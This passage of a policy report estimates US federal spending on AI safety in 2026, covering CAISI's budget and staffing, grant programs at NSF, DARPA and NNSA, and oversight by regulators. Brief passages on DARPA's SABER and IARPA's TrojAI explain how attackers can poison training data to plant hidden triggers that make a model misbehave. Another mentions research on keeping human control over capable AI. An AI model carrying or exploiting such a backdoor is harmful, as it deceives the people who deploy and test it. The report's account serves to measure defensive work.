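At that rate, $84 million would support about 185 people, and $26 million would support about 57. IFP's published ratios give a total somewhat below its $84 million. IFP assumes one support employee for every six to ten technical employees. Adding the cost of those support employees to the $52 million, and then adding overhead, contracts and computing, gives $74 million to $79 million. Leadership posts outside the ratio might account for some of the difference, and IFP describes its total as "up to" $84 million.

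IFP's cost per employee looks realistic compared with the government's own plans. NIST's requested increase comes to about $472,000 per new position, 4% more than IFP's figure. But NIST would pay lower salaries and spend nearly a third of its increase on research contracts and outside services, whereas contracts and grants make up less than a tenth of IFP's total. If a larger center bought in as much expertise as NIST plans to, IFP's allowance for contracts would be too small.

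The number of employees affects the estimates more than any of the percentages, because almost every other cost rises with it. Ten percent more staff would add $8.4 million to the larger estimate, while doubling the allowance for computing would add only $5.7 million. The staffing figures are also the hardest to check. IFP based them on conversations with members of leading AI evaluation organizations and on staffing levels at similar institutions, including the UK's AI Security Institute. People who test AI models know what the work involves, but they may also be inclined to think more of it is needed.

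CAISI might do useful work for much less than $84 million if it relied more on others. The AI Action Plan recommends its tasks but does not legally require them, and CAISI may not need to do all of them itself. IFP acknowledges that companies are already good at testing models' general abilities, that the Energy and Homeland Security departments could help build tests for weapons risks, and that researchers outside government can do much of the work on hidden flaws in models. It also expects CAISI to need fewer test developers once the first set of tests is ready, although those employees could then run the tests.

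The overhead calculation also has problems. The 1.8 multiplier comes from NIST as a whole, which runs physical laboratories and a neutron research center, but CAISI mostly needs people and computers. The extra 10% for overhead may also cover some of the same costs as the multiplier. Removing that 10% would lower the larger estimate by about $7.6 million.

Other assumptions could make the estimate too low. IFP allows about $5.7 million a year for computing at the larger center. Testing AI agents on long tasks can take a lot of computing, and the cost would grow if CAISI had to test every major new model several times. Free access from AI companies would reduce the cost, but CAISI would then depend on the companies it was testing. IFP also notes that the flat salary it assumes is too low for senior technical staff, though too high for administrators.

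The $84 million is best treated as a plausible cost for an ambitious version of CAISI. Only part of it would belong in the narrow count, because it would also pay for tracking foreign competitors and helping American companies shape international standards. The president's request for $27 million would already cover IFP's smaller estimate. However, IFP points out that the administration prepared that request before Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed how much better AI had become at cyberattacks.

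### Staff, leadership and published work

NIST does not report CAISI's staff numbers separately. NIST's whole AI program had 93 positions in FY2026, so CAISI must have fewer. At IFP's cost per employee, $10 million would pay for about 22 people and $15 million for about 33. These estimates are rough because CAISI can also use staff on loan from other agencies.

Low pay makes it hard for CAISI to grow quickly. Kratsios told the House committee that the experts CAISI needs can easily earn more at private companies, and that he would like to recruit them for temporary "tours of duty". NIST requested salaries for most of the new specialists that are 13% to 26% below the salary IFP assumed, and IFP thinks senior researchers would need more than it assumed.

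H.R. 9363 would allow the center to pay up to 15 technical experts as much as the vice president earns. That could make a real difference to an office of 30 people, but it would cover fewer than one in twelve employees at a center of 185. Obernolte also proposed lifting the limit, but withdrew that amendment too because he did not yet know the right number.

CAISI has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The center has had no permanent leader since then, and the head of NIST is also its acting director, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a November Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Other staff have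 also left.

The White House has taken closer control of the center. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report in October that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials there. By November, the center's leaders had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials. Some critics fear that this will let politics influence the center's findings, while others think it could bring more prominence and money. If the three officials move to the White House payroll, NIST's budget will no longer include some of the cost of running the center.

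In June 2026, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of AI models, according to Transformer, and the center had not resumed publishing by early November. NIST had told Congress that the requested budget increase would raise the number of assessments published in FY2027 from four to eight, and to twelve a year by 2029. If the halt continues, the center will miss those targets regardless of its funding.

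CAISI has continued to test models, and even unpublished results can help officials and the companies whose models it tests. But outsiders can't easily tell whether extra money is producing more or better tests. Forecasters can measure the center's spending, but that may not be a good measure of safety. H.R. 9363 would let the director decide what to publish, and would give the center no power to regulate companies or make them act on its findings.

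### Comparison with the UK institute

People who want more money for CAISI often compare it with the UK's AI Security Institute, which does similar work for the British government. In July, Transformer reported that the UK institute had "almost six times" CAISI's funding. In November, the Associated Press reported that the UK institute's budget was about eight times CAISI's.

These ratios differ mainly because of CAISI's loan. Transformer starts from $15 million, so its ratio of a little under six implies a UK budget of a little under $90 million. The Associated Press starts from the $10 million appropriation, which implies about $80 million. CAISI's budget did not shrink relative to its British counterpart's between July and November.

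Neither story gives the UK institute's budget in pounds, so $80 million to $90 million is an estimate based on rounded ratios. The exchange rate could account for some of the remaining difference. Britain's financial year also starts in April, six months before the American one. A more precise comparison would require checking the institute's own accounts, including whether they cover grants to outside researchers and computing costs.

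Transformer also reports that the UK institute has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. Its budget is almost six times as large, so it has less than twice as much to spend per employee. Higher pay, or more spending on computing or outside research, could explain some of the difference per employee.

The UK institute's estimated budget is close to the $84 million that IFP proposes for a fully equipped CAISI. This is only limited support for IFP's figure, because IFP used the UK institute's staffing as one of its guides. But the UK institute does show that a government can run a testing center of about that size, even with a much smaller national budget than the US has. IFP calculates that the US would have to spend $850 million a year to devote the same share of its budget to testing AI.

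The UK institute's work is also more visible. Transformer found that when OpenAI and Anthropic released information about their latest models in mid-2026, both companies listed several vulnerabilities discovered by the UK institute and none discovered by CAISI. This is weak evidence about what the extra money achieves, since CAISI may have reported problems privately. Like CAISI, the UK institute has no direct power to regulate AI companies, but it appears to have more influence within its own government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI.

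## Safety research paid for by science, defense and energy agencies

Most federal research on AI safety outside CAISI consists of grants, contracts and staff time within programs that have broader aims. Agencies often publish what they spend on AI research but almost never the share that goes to safety, so estimating their safety spending usually requires estimating that share. Unless noted otherwise, the estimates here are for FY2026 and belong in the middle count.

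### NIST's research outside CAISI

NIST has about $45 million for AI in FY2026 in addition to CAISI's funding. Its Information Technology Laboratory uses such funds to find better ways to measure whether AI systems are trustworthy and to write technical standards for them.

Only some of this is safety work. NIST (2026) described eight main efforts outside CAISI to its advisory committee in March. Four clearly belong in the middle count: evaluations of generative AI, a project that helps organizations assess the risks of their own systems, security standards for AI data centers, and draft standards for testing and documenting AI. Two belong in part. A cybersecurity guide covers both protecting AI systems and using AI for cyber defense, and a benchmark for deepfake detectors is mainly meant to give courts reliable evidence. The other two don't count: pilot projects on AI and productivity, and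 NIST's own use of chatbots and coding assistants.

If the eight efforts cost the same, and half of each partial one counted, five eighths of the $45 million, or about $28 million, would be safety spending. The efforts surely don't cost the same, and the budget also pays for brain-inspired computer hardware. NIST may pay for its own chatbots from another account. A range of $15 million to $40 million allows for these uncertainties.

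The administration's FY2027 request would keep funding for this research at $46 million. NIST requested $73 million for AI, including $27 million for CAISI, compared with the $56 million enacted for FY2026, which included $10 million for CAISI. Flat funding compares well with the cuts proposed for most of NIST's other research.

### The National Science Foundation's safety program

NSF has run one grant program specifically for AI safety. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) invited proposals in February 2023, with deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024. NSF has since archived the call.

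NSF announced $10.9 million for 11 projects to design AI systems with safety guarantees that researchers could state precisely and test. One, at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, set out to help AI systems recognize data unlike anything in their training, so that they would not make confident decisions about unfamiliar situations. A University of Virginia team planned to generate rare but realistic traffic situations that might make a self-driving car fail, then use them to find and fix faults in its software.

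Most of the projects dealt with vehicles, robots, power systems or general learning methods. Two were closer to the concerns behind the narrow count. Harvard researchers sought theoretical assurances that generative AI would behave as intended, and a team from UCLA and the University of Illinois worked on verifying the output of similar systems. The program therefore belongs in the middle count, and perhaps a fifth of it also belongs in the narrow count.

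The program's yearly cost takes some working out, and the same steps apply to any grant program:

1. **Remove private money.** Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker concerned about risks from advanced AI, recommended giving NSF $5 million for the program. HigherGov, a database of federal grants and contracts, lists planned funding of $20 million. If the $5 million was part of that total, a quarter of the money was not federal.
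2. **Apply the same fraction to the awards.** Three quarters of $10.9 million is about $8.2 million.
3. **Divide by the length of the grants.** Over three or four years, which is typical for NSF, this comes to $2.0 million to $2.7 million a year.

If the second round brought the program to its planned $20 million, the federal share would be $15 million, or $5 million a year over three years. But if NSF committed the grants in full at the start, a tally of FY2026 obligations would include nothing for the program.

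### Safety in NSF's other AI research

NSF has not replaced the program with another of the same kind. It funds similar work through its general AI grants and through AI Forge, a new partnership with the Pentagon's research agency.

The general grants are much larger. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) puts the agency's total AI funding at $965 million in FY2025 and requests $655 million for FY2027. It gives no figure for FY2026, but Congress cut NSF's overall funding by 3.4% that year, so AI would have received about $930 million if it kept its share.

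The FY2025 figure needs some caution. NSF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, from the previous year's request, puts AI funding in FY2024 at $636 million. Reported AI funding therefore rose by more than half in a year when Congress held agencies' funding flat. NSF may have moved about $330 million into AI research, or it may have started counting more of its existing grants as AI. If it only changed the count, the added grants probably include little safety research.

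NSF's FY2026 request would have raised its total AI funding by 3% but cut AI funding by 17% in the computing directorate, which ran Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. Most of the increases would have gone to biology, the geosciences, and mathematics and physical sciences. Researchers in those fields mainly use AI as a tool, so total AI funding could have grown while safety research declined.

NSF's descriptions of its plans are also a poor guide to its spending on AI safety. The FY2026 request listed "explainability and robustness" among the topics NSF would support. The FY2027 request instead lists "interpretability, control and robustness", which sounds closer to research on advanced AI. But NSF requested the same amount for AI in both years, $655.23 million.

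There is no published figure for safety's share, so this estimate sets a minimum and a maximum. Safe Learning-Enabled Systems and an institute on trustworthy AI, both described below, together receive less than 1% of NSF's AI funding. Other grants must include some work on reliability, so 1% is a cautious minimum. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025) offers some help with the maximum. It recommends that agencies move 5% to 10% of their AI research money into security and assurance. It does not measure existing spending, but an advocate would be less likely to propose such a shift if the existing share were already well above 10%.

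The table at the end of this section uses 1%, 4% and 10% of $930 million, or $9 million, $37 million and $93 million. The 4% figure is a judgment. If the computing directorate still handles just over half of NSF's AI money, as it did in FY2024, 4% of the total equals about 7% of the directorate's share.

An analyst could improve on this in a few days using NSF's public award database. They would search active grants for terms such as "robustness", "interpretability" and "verification", read a random sample to see how many concern safety, and divide each grant's amount by its length in years. They would then read a second sample, from AI grants without those terms, to estimate how much the search had missed.

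### The AI research institutes

The National AI Research Institutes are university centers that usually receive about five years of funding. According to NITRD, agencies spent $118.5 million on them in FY2023 and requested $72.3 million for FY2025. Most of this money funds work that has little to do with safety.

The main exception is TRAILS, which studies trustworthy AI. In a recent funding round, NSF announced $100 million for five institutes and a central hub, or a little under $20 million per institute. Over five years, that is about $4 million a year each. If TRAILS costs about the same and perhaps half of its work counts as safety, about $2 million a year belongs in the middle count.

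The five institutes in that round study mental health, materials, education, drug development and collaboration between people and AI, and none focuses on safety. Capital One and Intel contributed to the $100 million. For FY2027, NSF plans new institute funding for AI in science and for work that combines AI with quantum computing. Growth in the institutes' budget would therefore be weak evidence of growth in safety research.

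### AI Forge

AI Forge is the federal research program outside CAISI that comes closest to the concerns of people worried about advanced AI. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, developed it with NSF and in close collaboration with CAISI. DARPA (2026) traces it to a recommendation in the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. Kraprayoon had proposed a similar consortium under DARPA and NSF a month earlier.

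The program began with three subjects, described in University of Colorado Boulder's *NSF-DARPA Request for Information*. Interpretability research aims to make an AI system's behavior and decisions understandable to people. Control research looks for strong evidence that a system will stay within set limits, and lays the groundwork for keeping "meaningful human control over future, more capable AI systems". Adversarial robustness is the ability to withstand deliberate attacks. According to GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, the program's website later listed a fourth subject, assurance.

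The control research belongs in the narrow count, as does some of the interpretability research. Much of the work on adversarial robustness would be just as useful for ordinary military software, so it belongs only in the middle count. Without a budget for each subject, a reasonable guess is that half the funding belongs in the narrow count.

DARPA's *AI Forge* describes a forum of companies, universities and government agencies, run by a nonprofit, that will choose and fund university projects addressing a published list of challenges. DARPA received nearly 130 responses when it asked universities in June 2026 about their capabilities, so a shortage of interested researchers is unlikely to limit the program.

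Neither agency's public description gives a yearly budget. Granted AI, a company that serves grant applicants, reported that projects would receive about $750,000 to $3 million, last up to a year, and include several awards annually. GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum* lists 15 challenges. These figures allow a rough estimate for a full year:

| Assumption | Awards | Average award | Yearly cost |
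|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | $0.75 million | $4 million |
| Central | 10 | $1.9 million | $19 million |
| High, one award per challenge | 15 | $3 million | $45 million |

The central figure is nearly twice CAISI's FY2026 appropriation, but little of it would fall in that year. In late August 2026, GovSignals' *About AI Forge* showed 129 participating institutions and no active projects, and the first funding round had closed. FY2026 ended about a month later, so a reasonable allowance for that year is $2 million for setting up and running the forum, or up to $19 million if the government committed money for the first projects in September.

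DARPA hopes that AI companies will invest in the same research, but their contributions would not be federal spending. DARPA and NSF may also both report the program in their own budgets, so adding their figures together could count the same money twice.

### DARPA and the intelligence agencies

DARPA paid for research on reliable AI long before AI Forge. Its GARD program, which dates from 2019, developed defenses against inputs designed to fool machine-learning systems. AI Quantified, announced in 2024, looks for mathematical guarantees about what an AI system can and can't do.

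A newer program, SABER, deals with attacks on AI the military already uses. An enemy could, for example, corrupt the data used to train a target-recognition system. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) invited proposals in March 2025 for research on finding such weaknesses before an enemy does. The program belongs in the middle count because its purpose is to make military AI more secure.

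One SABER contract has a public price. DARPA awarded BAE Systems $3.9 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). If the contract lasts two years, SABER costs at least about $2 million a year. Five contracts of that size would cost about $10 million a year, and ten about $20 million. Five and ten are guesses, which anyone with access to federal award records could replace with the actual number of contracts.

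DARPA also opened a year-long call for research ideas in June 2026, *Information Processing Techniques Office Office-Wide* (2026). Its aims include reducing the risk of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its operators did not intend. Any awards would probably fall mostly in FY2027 or later.

The best source for DARPA's yearly spending is its budget justification book, which explains its request to Congress. The book lists planned spending by project and year, while contract announcements often give only a contract's maximum value.

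Even the justification books can be misleading, because DARPA rearranged many of its budget lines for FY2026. Forecast International's *DARPA's Advanced Technology Development and Commercialization* (2026) shows one project, Advanced Systems, going from nothing in FY2025 to $445 million in FY2026, and another going from nothing to $974 million. The two projects combine efforts that DARPA previously funded under other names, so most of the apparent $1.4 billion in growth isn't real.

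The lines are also too broad to treat as safety spending. HigherGov's *Advanced Enabling Technologies* lists a DARPA request of $345.6 million for FY2026 that covers AI, cybersecurity, electronics, quantum science, communications and new materials. That figure is an upper limit on any safety program within the line, but it is far too high to be very useful.

The government's tally of AI research is a better starting point. The Pentagon, including DARPA, accounted for about a third of the $2.36 billion for core AI research in FY2025, or roughly $790 million. Applying the same shares as for NSF gives $8 million, $32 million and $79 million for Pentagon safety research other than SABER and AI Forge. The military's share could well be higher than NSF's, because soldiers need equipment that works when an enemy is trying to break it. But much military research aims to give AI new abilities instead,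 and no published figure shows how much goes to each purpose.

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the intelligence agencies' research arm, began a program called TrojAI in 2019 that developed ways to detect hidden triggers in AI models. An attacker can plant a trigger by adding examples to a model's training data that teach it to misbehave whenever it sees, for example, a certain sticker on a road sign. The model otherwise behaves normally, so ordinary tests don't reveal the problem.

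TrojAI belongs in the middle count, but the government's AI research tables don't list IARPA, and the government publishes intelligence spending only as broad totals. Unclassified contracts could give a minimum spending figure for some programs. Without them, there is no basis for an IARPA figure, so the table leaves it blank.

### Testing the military's own AI

The Defense Department also tests AI as part of buying and using it. Its Super Intelligence Office supports testing across the department, and the armed services test their own aircraft, vehicles and software. Only the reliability tests belong in the middle count.

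The Pentagon could spend several times CAISI's budget on AI safety testing without an analyst noticing, because the amount would be a tiny share of its research budget. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) puts the Pentagon's FY2027 request for research, development, test and evaluation at $343.7 billion. One ten-thousandth of that is $34 million, more than the $27 million requested for CAISI.

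Contract data offer another way to estimate this spending. Denford and colleagues' figures imply that agencies committed about $2.9 billion a year to AI contracts, most of it probably military. If 1% to 3% of that paid for tests of reliability and security, those tests would cost $29 million to $87 million a year. Testing usually takes much more than 1% of a software project, but most of it checks whether the product does what the buyer ordered. The percentages are illustrations, and this estimate is among the weakest in the table. Some of the contracts may be for research already included in the Pentagon's $790 million.

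### Nuclear, chemical and biological dangers

The Energy Department's laboratories can run some safety tests that few other organizations can. To judge whether an AI model gives useful advice on building a nuclear weapon, a tester must know which answers are right, and much of that knowledge is secret. NNSA, the department's nuclear security agency, oversees the laboratories that design the country's nuclear weapons.

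NNSA's plan for facilities to red-team AI models is the largest identifiable item in the narrow count outside CAISI. Flat funding in FY2025 made it harder to start anything new, so NNSA may not have received the $30 million increase it requested. But some of the unexplained $22 million rise in its core AI research that year could have gone to red-teaming. The estimate here is $10 million, within a range of zero to $30 million, because the flat budget seems the stronger evidence.

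The Energy Department spends much larger sums on AI work that is not for safety. The House Science Committee reports that the 2025 reconciliation law gave the department $150 million to prepare scientific data for AI and NNSA $115 million to speed up national security work with AI. The department also leads the Genesis Mission, an effort to make American science more productive by using AI to connect supercomputers, laboratories and data. This spending does not belong in the three counts unless later documents show that part of it paid for safety tests.

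CAISI coordinates tests of AI models for national security dangers through a task force called TRAINS. According to NIST's March presentation, its other members are the Energy, Defense and Homeland Security departments, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They help assess the models' abilities in cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, but no published budget shows how much they spend on this work.

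If each of the five members provides the equivalent of two full-time specialists, at the $454,000 each implied by IFP's plan for CAISI, staff time for the tests would cost about $4.5 million a year. Half a specialist from each member would cost about $1 million, and five from each about $11 million. The tests belong in the narrow count. Classified testing could cost more, especially if agencies need their own secure computers.

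The only figure for the Homeland Security Department's separate research on AI security, software and privacy is the $16 million increase requested for FY2025. The table uses $4 million because Congress kept funding flat that year and not all of the money was for AI.

That leaves roughly $2.3 billion of AI research at NIH and other agencies. Most of it uses AI to study something else, such as disease, so its safety share is probably lower than NSF's. A share of 0.5% would be $12 million, and 2% would be $46 million. NIH appears to use fixed percentages, so a more detailed estimate would add little accuracy.

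### What the FY2027 budget could change

The president's FY2027 request would cut most of the civilian budgets that fund this research. NSF's discretionary funding would fall 55%, from $8.75 billion to $3.96 billion.

AI would do better than other fields. Government Executive (2026) found that the request broadly spared AI from major cuts, and quoted the administration's statement that it "maintains funding" for AI research at key agencies. At NSF, AI funding would be maintained only compared with the previous request. It would fall by 32% from the FY2025 level, though AI's share of the foundation's budget would grow from 11% to 17%.

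If safety research kept a 4% share of NSF's AI money, its funding would fall from about $37 million to $26 million. That $11 million loss would offset about two thirds of the $16 million increase the administration wants for CAISI. A forecast based only on CAISI would show rapid growth and miss the decline at NSF.

The request would probably hurt new research most. According to the House Science Committee, NSF expects that it would fund 7% of the proposals it receives under this budget, down from 18%. AI safety is a young field, and many of its researchers have yet to win their first federal grant. NSF could protect them by giving safety a larger share of its AI money, but its request includes no such commitment.

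Congress is unlikely to accept the whole cut. The administration requested about the same amount for NSF in FY2026, and Congress provided more than twice as much. But researchers may not get appropriated money on time. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reported that lawmakers questioned Kratsios in July about nearly $1 billion in delayed NSF grants and about large differences between planned and actual spending for 2026. Kratsios was not aware of the details.

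At the same hearing, Kratsios promised $5 billion for the use of AI in science. The money will come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, so at least some of it may replace other research. The sum is larger than the estimated total for federal AI research in FY2025, but its stated purpose is scientific discovery, so counting it as safety spending would greatly overstate the increase in that spending.

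The defense request, by contrast, would increase military research and testing to $343.7 billion. That is well above the $200 billion the whole government spends on R&D in a typical recent year, although part of it depends on mandatory funding that Congress would have to approve separately. If Congress cut NSF and approved even part of the military increase, more of the country's AI safety research would probably take place at the Pentagon. The total amount of safety research might grow, but outsiders would find it harder to measure, and more of it would concern the reliability of military systems.

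### Estimates for each research line

The table gives FY2026 estimates in millions of dollars, because no agency publishes a yearly safety figure for any of these lines. "Medium" confidence means an official budget or award figure supports the estimate and the main uncertainty is how to divide it. "Low" means the estimate also depends on an assumed safety share or number of awards. "Very low" means even the starting figure is a poor match for the work.

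| Research line | Count | Low | Central | High | Source and method | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI research outside CAISI | Middle | 15 | 28 | 40 | NIST budget, divided by type of work | Medium |
| NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Middle, about a fifth narrow | 0 | 2 | 5 | NSF awards, less private money, spread over several years | Medium |
| TRAILS institute | Middle | 1 | 2 | 4 | Typical award from NSF, about half counted | Low |
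| NSF's other AI research | Middle | 9 | 37 | 93 | 1%, 4% and 10% of AI funding estimated from NSF | Low |
| AI Forge | Middle, about half narrow | 0 | 2 | 19 | Award sizes from Granted AI; project status from GovSignals | Low |
| DARPA's SABER | Middle | 2 | 10 | 20 | One contract reported by Military & Aerospace Electronics, multiplied | Low |
| Other Pentagon AI research | Middle | 8 | 32 | 79 | 1%, 4% and 10% of the Pentagon's core AI research | Low |
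| Reliability tests of military AI | Middle | 0 | 29 | 87 | Up to 3% of yearly AI contracts, from Denford and colleagues | Very low |
| IARPA's work on tampered models | Middle | – | – | – | No public budget | No estimate |
| NNSA's red-teaming of AI models | Narrow | 0 | 10 | 30 | FY2025 request, reduced because Congress kept funding flat | Low |
| Other agencies' work for TRAINS | Narrow | 1 | 5 | 11 | Members from NIST; assumed staff at IFP's cost per employee | Low |
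| Homeland Security's AI security research | Middle | 0 | 4 | 16 | FY2025 request, reduced for the same reason and for unrelated work | Low |
| AI research at NIH and other agencies | Middle | 0 | 12 | 46 | Up to 2% of the remaining federal AI research | Very low |

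## What regulators and security agencies spend on overseeing AI

Spending on AI oversight is harder to measure than spending on research grants, because oversight seldom has a title, a recipient or a dollar amount attached. An FDA reviewer may assess an AI tool that reads chest scans one week and an ordinary infusion pump the next, and the agency pays for both from the same account. To estimate the spending, an analyst therefore needs either an office with its own budget line, or the number of people who work on AI and the cost of employing each.

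The Transportation Department has one office with its own budget line, the Highly Automated Systems Safety Center of Excellence, which helps the department judge the safety of automated vehicles and similar technology. The center committed $8 million in FY2024, according to the budget appendix on govinfo. The next year's appendix, from the White House (2026), shows $1 million for FY2025, an estimated $4 million for FY2026 and nothing for FY2027. The FY2027 figure may rise, because the earlier appendix also showed nothing for FY2026.

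### AI medical devices: a full calculation

The FDA's program for medical devices and radiation-emitting products has $913.7 million for FY2026 and the equivalent of 2,323 full-time employees, according to the FDA's *Operating Plan for FY 2026*. If 5% of their time goes to AI devices, the calculation is:

$913.7 million ÷ 2,323 employees ≈ $393,000 per employee

2,323 employees × 5% ≈ 116 employees

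116 employees × $393,000 ≈ $46 million

The cost per employee covers far more than salary, since it includes the program's equipment, contracts and travel. The 5% is a guess, and the estimate would be $18 million at 2% and $91 million at 10%.

Taking 5% of the $913.7 million gives the same result, because the number of employees cancels out. Headcounts improve an estimate only when somebody has counted the people who work on AI. Without that count, an analyst could use the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices to calculate their share of a year's device authorizations. That share would need adjusting if AI devices take longer to review than others.

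This work belongs in the broad count, but someone might object that the FDA would have to review a tool for reading scans whether or not it used AI. On that view, only the extra work that AI creates should count, such as checking how a device will behave after its software changes. That figure would be much smaller, but nobody outside the agency could easily calculate it.

### Automated driving and consumer protection

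The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for cars and investigates defects, including those in automated driving systems. Its Office of Automation Safety has no line in the summary tables of NHTSA's *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027*. The account that pays for vehicle safety has $200 million and 390 full-time employees in FY2026, or about $513,000 per employee. That is more than the FDA's figure, partly because the account also pays for outside research. At that rate, if 25 people work on automated driving, they cost about $13 million. The total would be $5 million for 10 people and $26 million for 50.

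The account's cost per employee would rise by a quarter between FY2025 and the FY2027 request, as staff falls 24%, from 484 to 368, and funding falls only 5%. This is because the department is moving services such as computing and procurement into a central office, and the account's payments for shared services would rise from $27 million to $65 million. An estimate based on cost per employee would therefore show a team of 25 spending 25% more on oversight even if its work didn't change.

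NHTSA has also lost people who did this work or could have done it. It was losing more than a quarter of its staff in 2025 while investigating Tesla, Waymo and other companies, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Shedding More Than 25% of Employees* (2025).

Oversight of automated driving belongs in the broad count, but skeptics could cite the FY2027 request as a reason to leave some of it out. Under that request, NHTSA's automation office will work on removing "unnecessary regulatory barriers", and the agency plans to speed up exemptions from vehicle standards. Some of the staff time in the estimate therefore goes to getting automated cars onto the road sooner. The exemption process can still protect the public if NHTSA attaches conditions to the exemptions and enforces them.

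AI spending at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, is harder to estimate because the agency's AI cases are part of its general consumer protection work. At $400,000 per employee, close to the FDA's cost, 20 people working on AI would cost $8 million, and five to 40 people would cost $2 million to $16 million. These staff numbers are assumptions, and a count of the lawyers named in the FTC's AI cases would be a better starting point.

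An analyst who counts every FTC case that mentions AI will include ordinary fraud cases, such as one against someone selling a worthless investment scheme as "AI-powered." There is a good argument for leaving such cases out of the broad count, while a case about a chatbot that harms children clearly belongs in it.

### Exports of AI chips

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the limits on selling advanced AI chips abroad. It could contribute more to growth in the broad count than any other regulator. Kessler (2026) told Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* that the bureau's enforcement unit had $122 million and 299 positions in FY2026. The administration wants to increase that to $301 million and 669 positions in FY2027.

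The current figures work out to about $408,000 per position. Some positions may be vacant, which would make the cost per employee higher. The requested increase works out to about $484,000 per new position, close to the $472,000 that NIST requested for each new position at CAISI.

No published figure shows how much of this work concerns AI. Kessler, who runs the bureau, described four recent cases. One involved servers containing advanced chips, two involved equipment or software for making chips, and the fourth involved other electronics and car software. The AI share could therefore be anywhere from a quarter to three quarters, depending on whether the chipmaking cases count, but he chose the cases for a hearing about the "AI Arms Race", so they probably overstate it. If the share were 10%, 25% or 50%, spending on AI-related work would be $12 million, $31 million or $61 million.

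If AI chip enforcement keeps a 25% share, the FY2027 request would raise spending on it from $31 million to $75 million. That $44 million increase is nearly three times the $16 million the administration wants to add at CAISI.

Congress may approve most of the requested increase. *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026) reports that the request would raise BIS's total budget from $235 million to $450 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill would provide $414.2 million, which would cover 83% of the increase, according to the committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. Hiring could take longer. GAO, Congress's auditing agency, found that BIS gained 182 positions between FY2013 and FY2024 and had no long-term workforce plan. The request would add twice that many to the enforcement unit alone in one year.

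Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that fines would cover the cost of the new agents, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). BIS imposed $324 million in penalties in 2025, more than its FY2026 budget. But income from fines is likely to be uneven, since a single settlement, with the chip equipment maker Applied Materials, came to $252 million. Fines also normally go to the Treasury, so BIS would still need appropriations to pay its staff.

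It is debatable whether chip controls count as AI oversight. They restrict who can obtain the hardware needed to train the most advanced models, and they may soon cover the models too. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict foreign access to a particular model, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technology experts in government.

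On the other hand, keeping chips out of China does not make American AI systems safer. Even Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), in its letter supporting the increase, mainly cites national security and America's technological lead. This report includes chip enforcement in its broad count but also gives a total without it.

### New duties from the White House

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave several agencies new work on advanced AI. It set deadlines of 30 or 60 days for most of that work (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

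| Task | Main agencies | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Test AI models' hacking abilities with a classified benchmark, and decide which models need special handling | National Security Agency (NSA), Treasury, Homeland Security | Narrow count |
| Arrange voluntary government access to those models for up to 30 days before companies give them to other trusted partners | Same agencies | Narrow count |
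| Set up a clearinghouse to find and fix software vulnerabilities | Treasury | Cyber defense, recorded separately |
| Strengthen the defenses of government computer systems | Defense, Homeland Security | Cyber defense, recorded separately |
| Look for existing grants that could fund AI tools for finding vulnerabilities | White House budget office | Cyber defense, recorded separately |
| Expand hiring of cybersecurity specialists | Office of Personnel Management | Depends on their jobs |
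| Prioritize prosecuting people who use AI for hacking | Justice | None |

The order provided no money. It applies "subject to the availability of appropriations", so agencies have to pay for the work from existing funds. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that this leaves the funding of the new requirements unclear, and that the Treasury made no specific FY2027 request for the clearinghouse. The administration had sent Congress its FY2027 budget two months before Trump signed the order, so the FY2028 request will better show whether the administration wants to pay for these tasks.

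Federal agencies often receive AI duties this way. GAO (2025) counted 94 AI requirements with government-wide reach that were in force by July 2025. Officials will spend some time on AI to meet a new requirement, but they may take that time from other work, including other AI oversight.

The White House's Super Intelligence Force will probably cost even less. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October 2026 and has 120 days to advise the president on AI risks. It has asked the president's science advisers to report on cybersecurity, biological threats and the control of AI models. National intelligence director Jay Clayton leads it, and most of its known members already hold government jobs. In Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, Representative Lori Trahan criticizes it for lacking authorization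 from Congress. The White House has announced no funding for it.

If 20 officials worked on it full time for 120 days, their time would cost about $3 million, at the $454,000 per person per year that IFP's plan for CAISI implies. Nearly all of that would fall in FY2027, and most would be salaries the government was paying anyway. The Justice Department's AI task force, announced in November, also draws its members from existing offices such as the FBI, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

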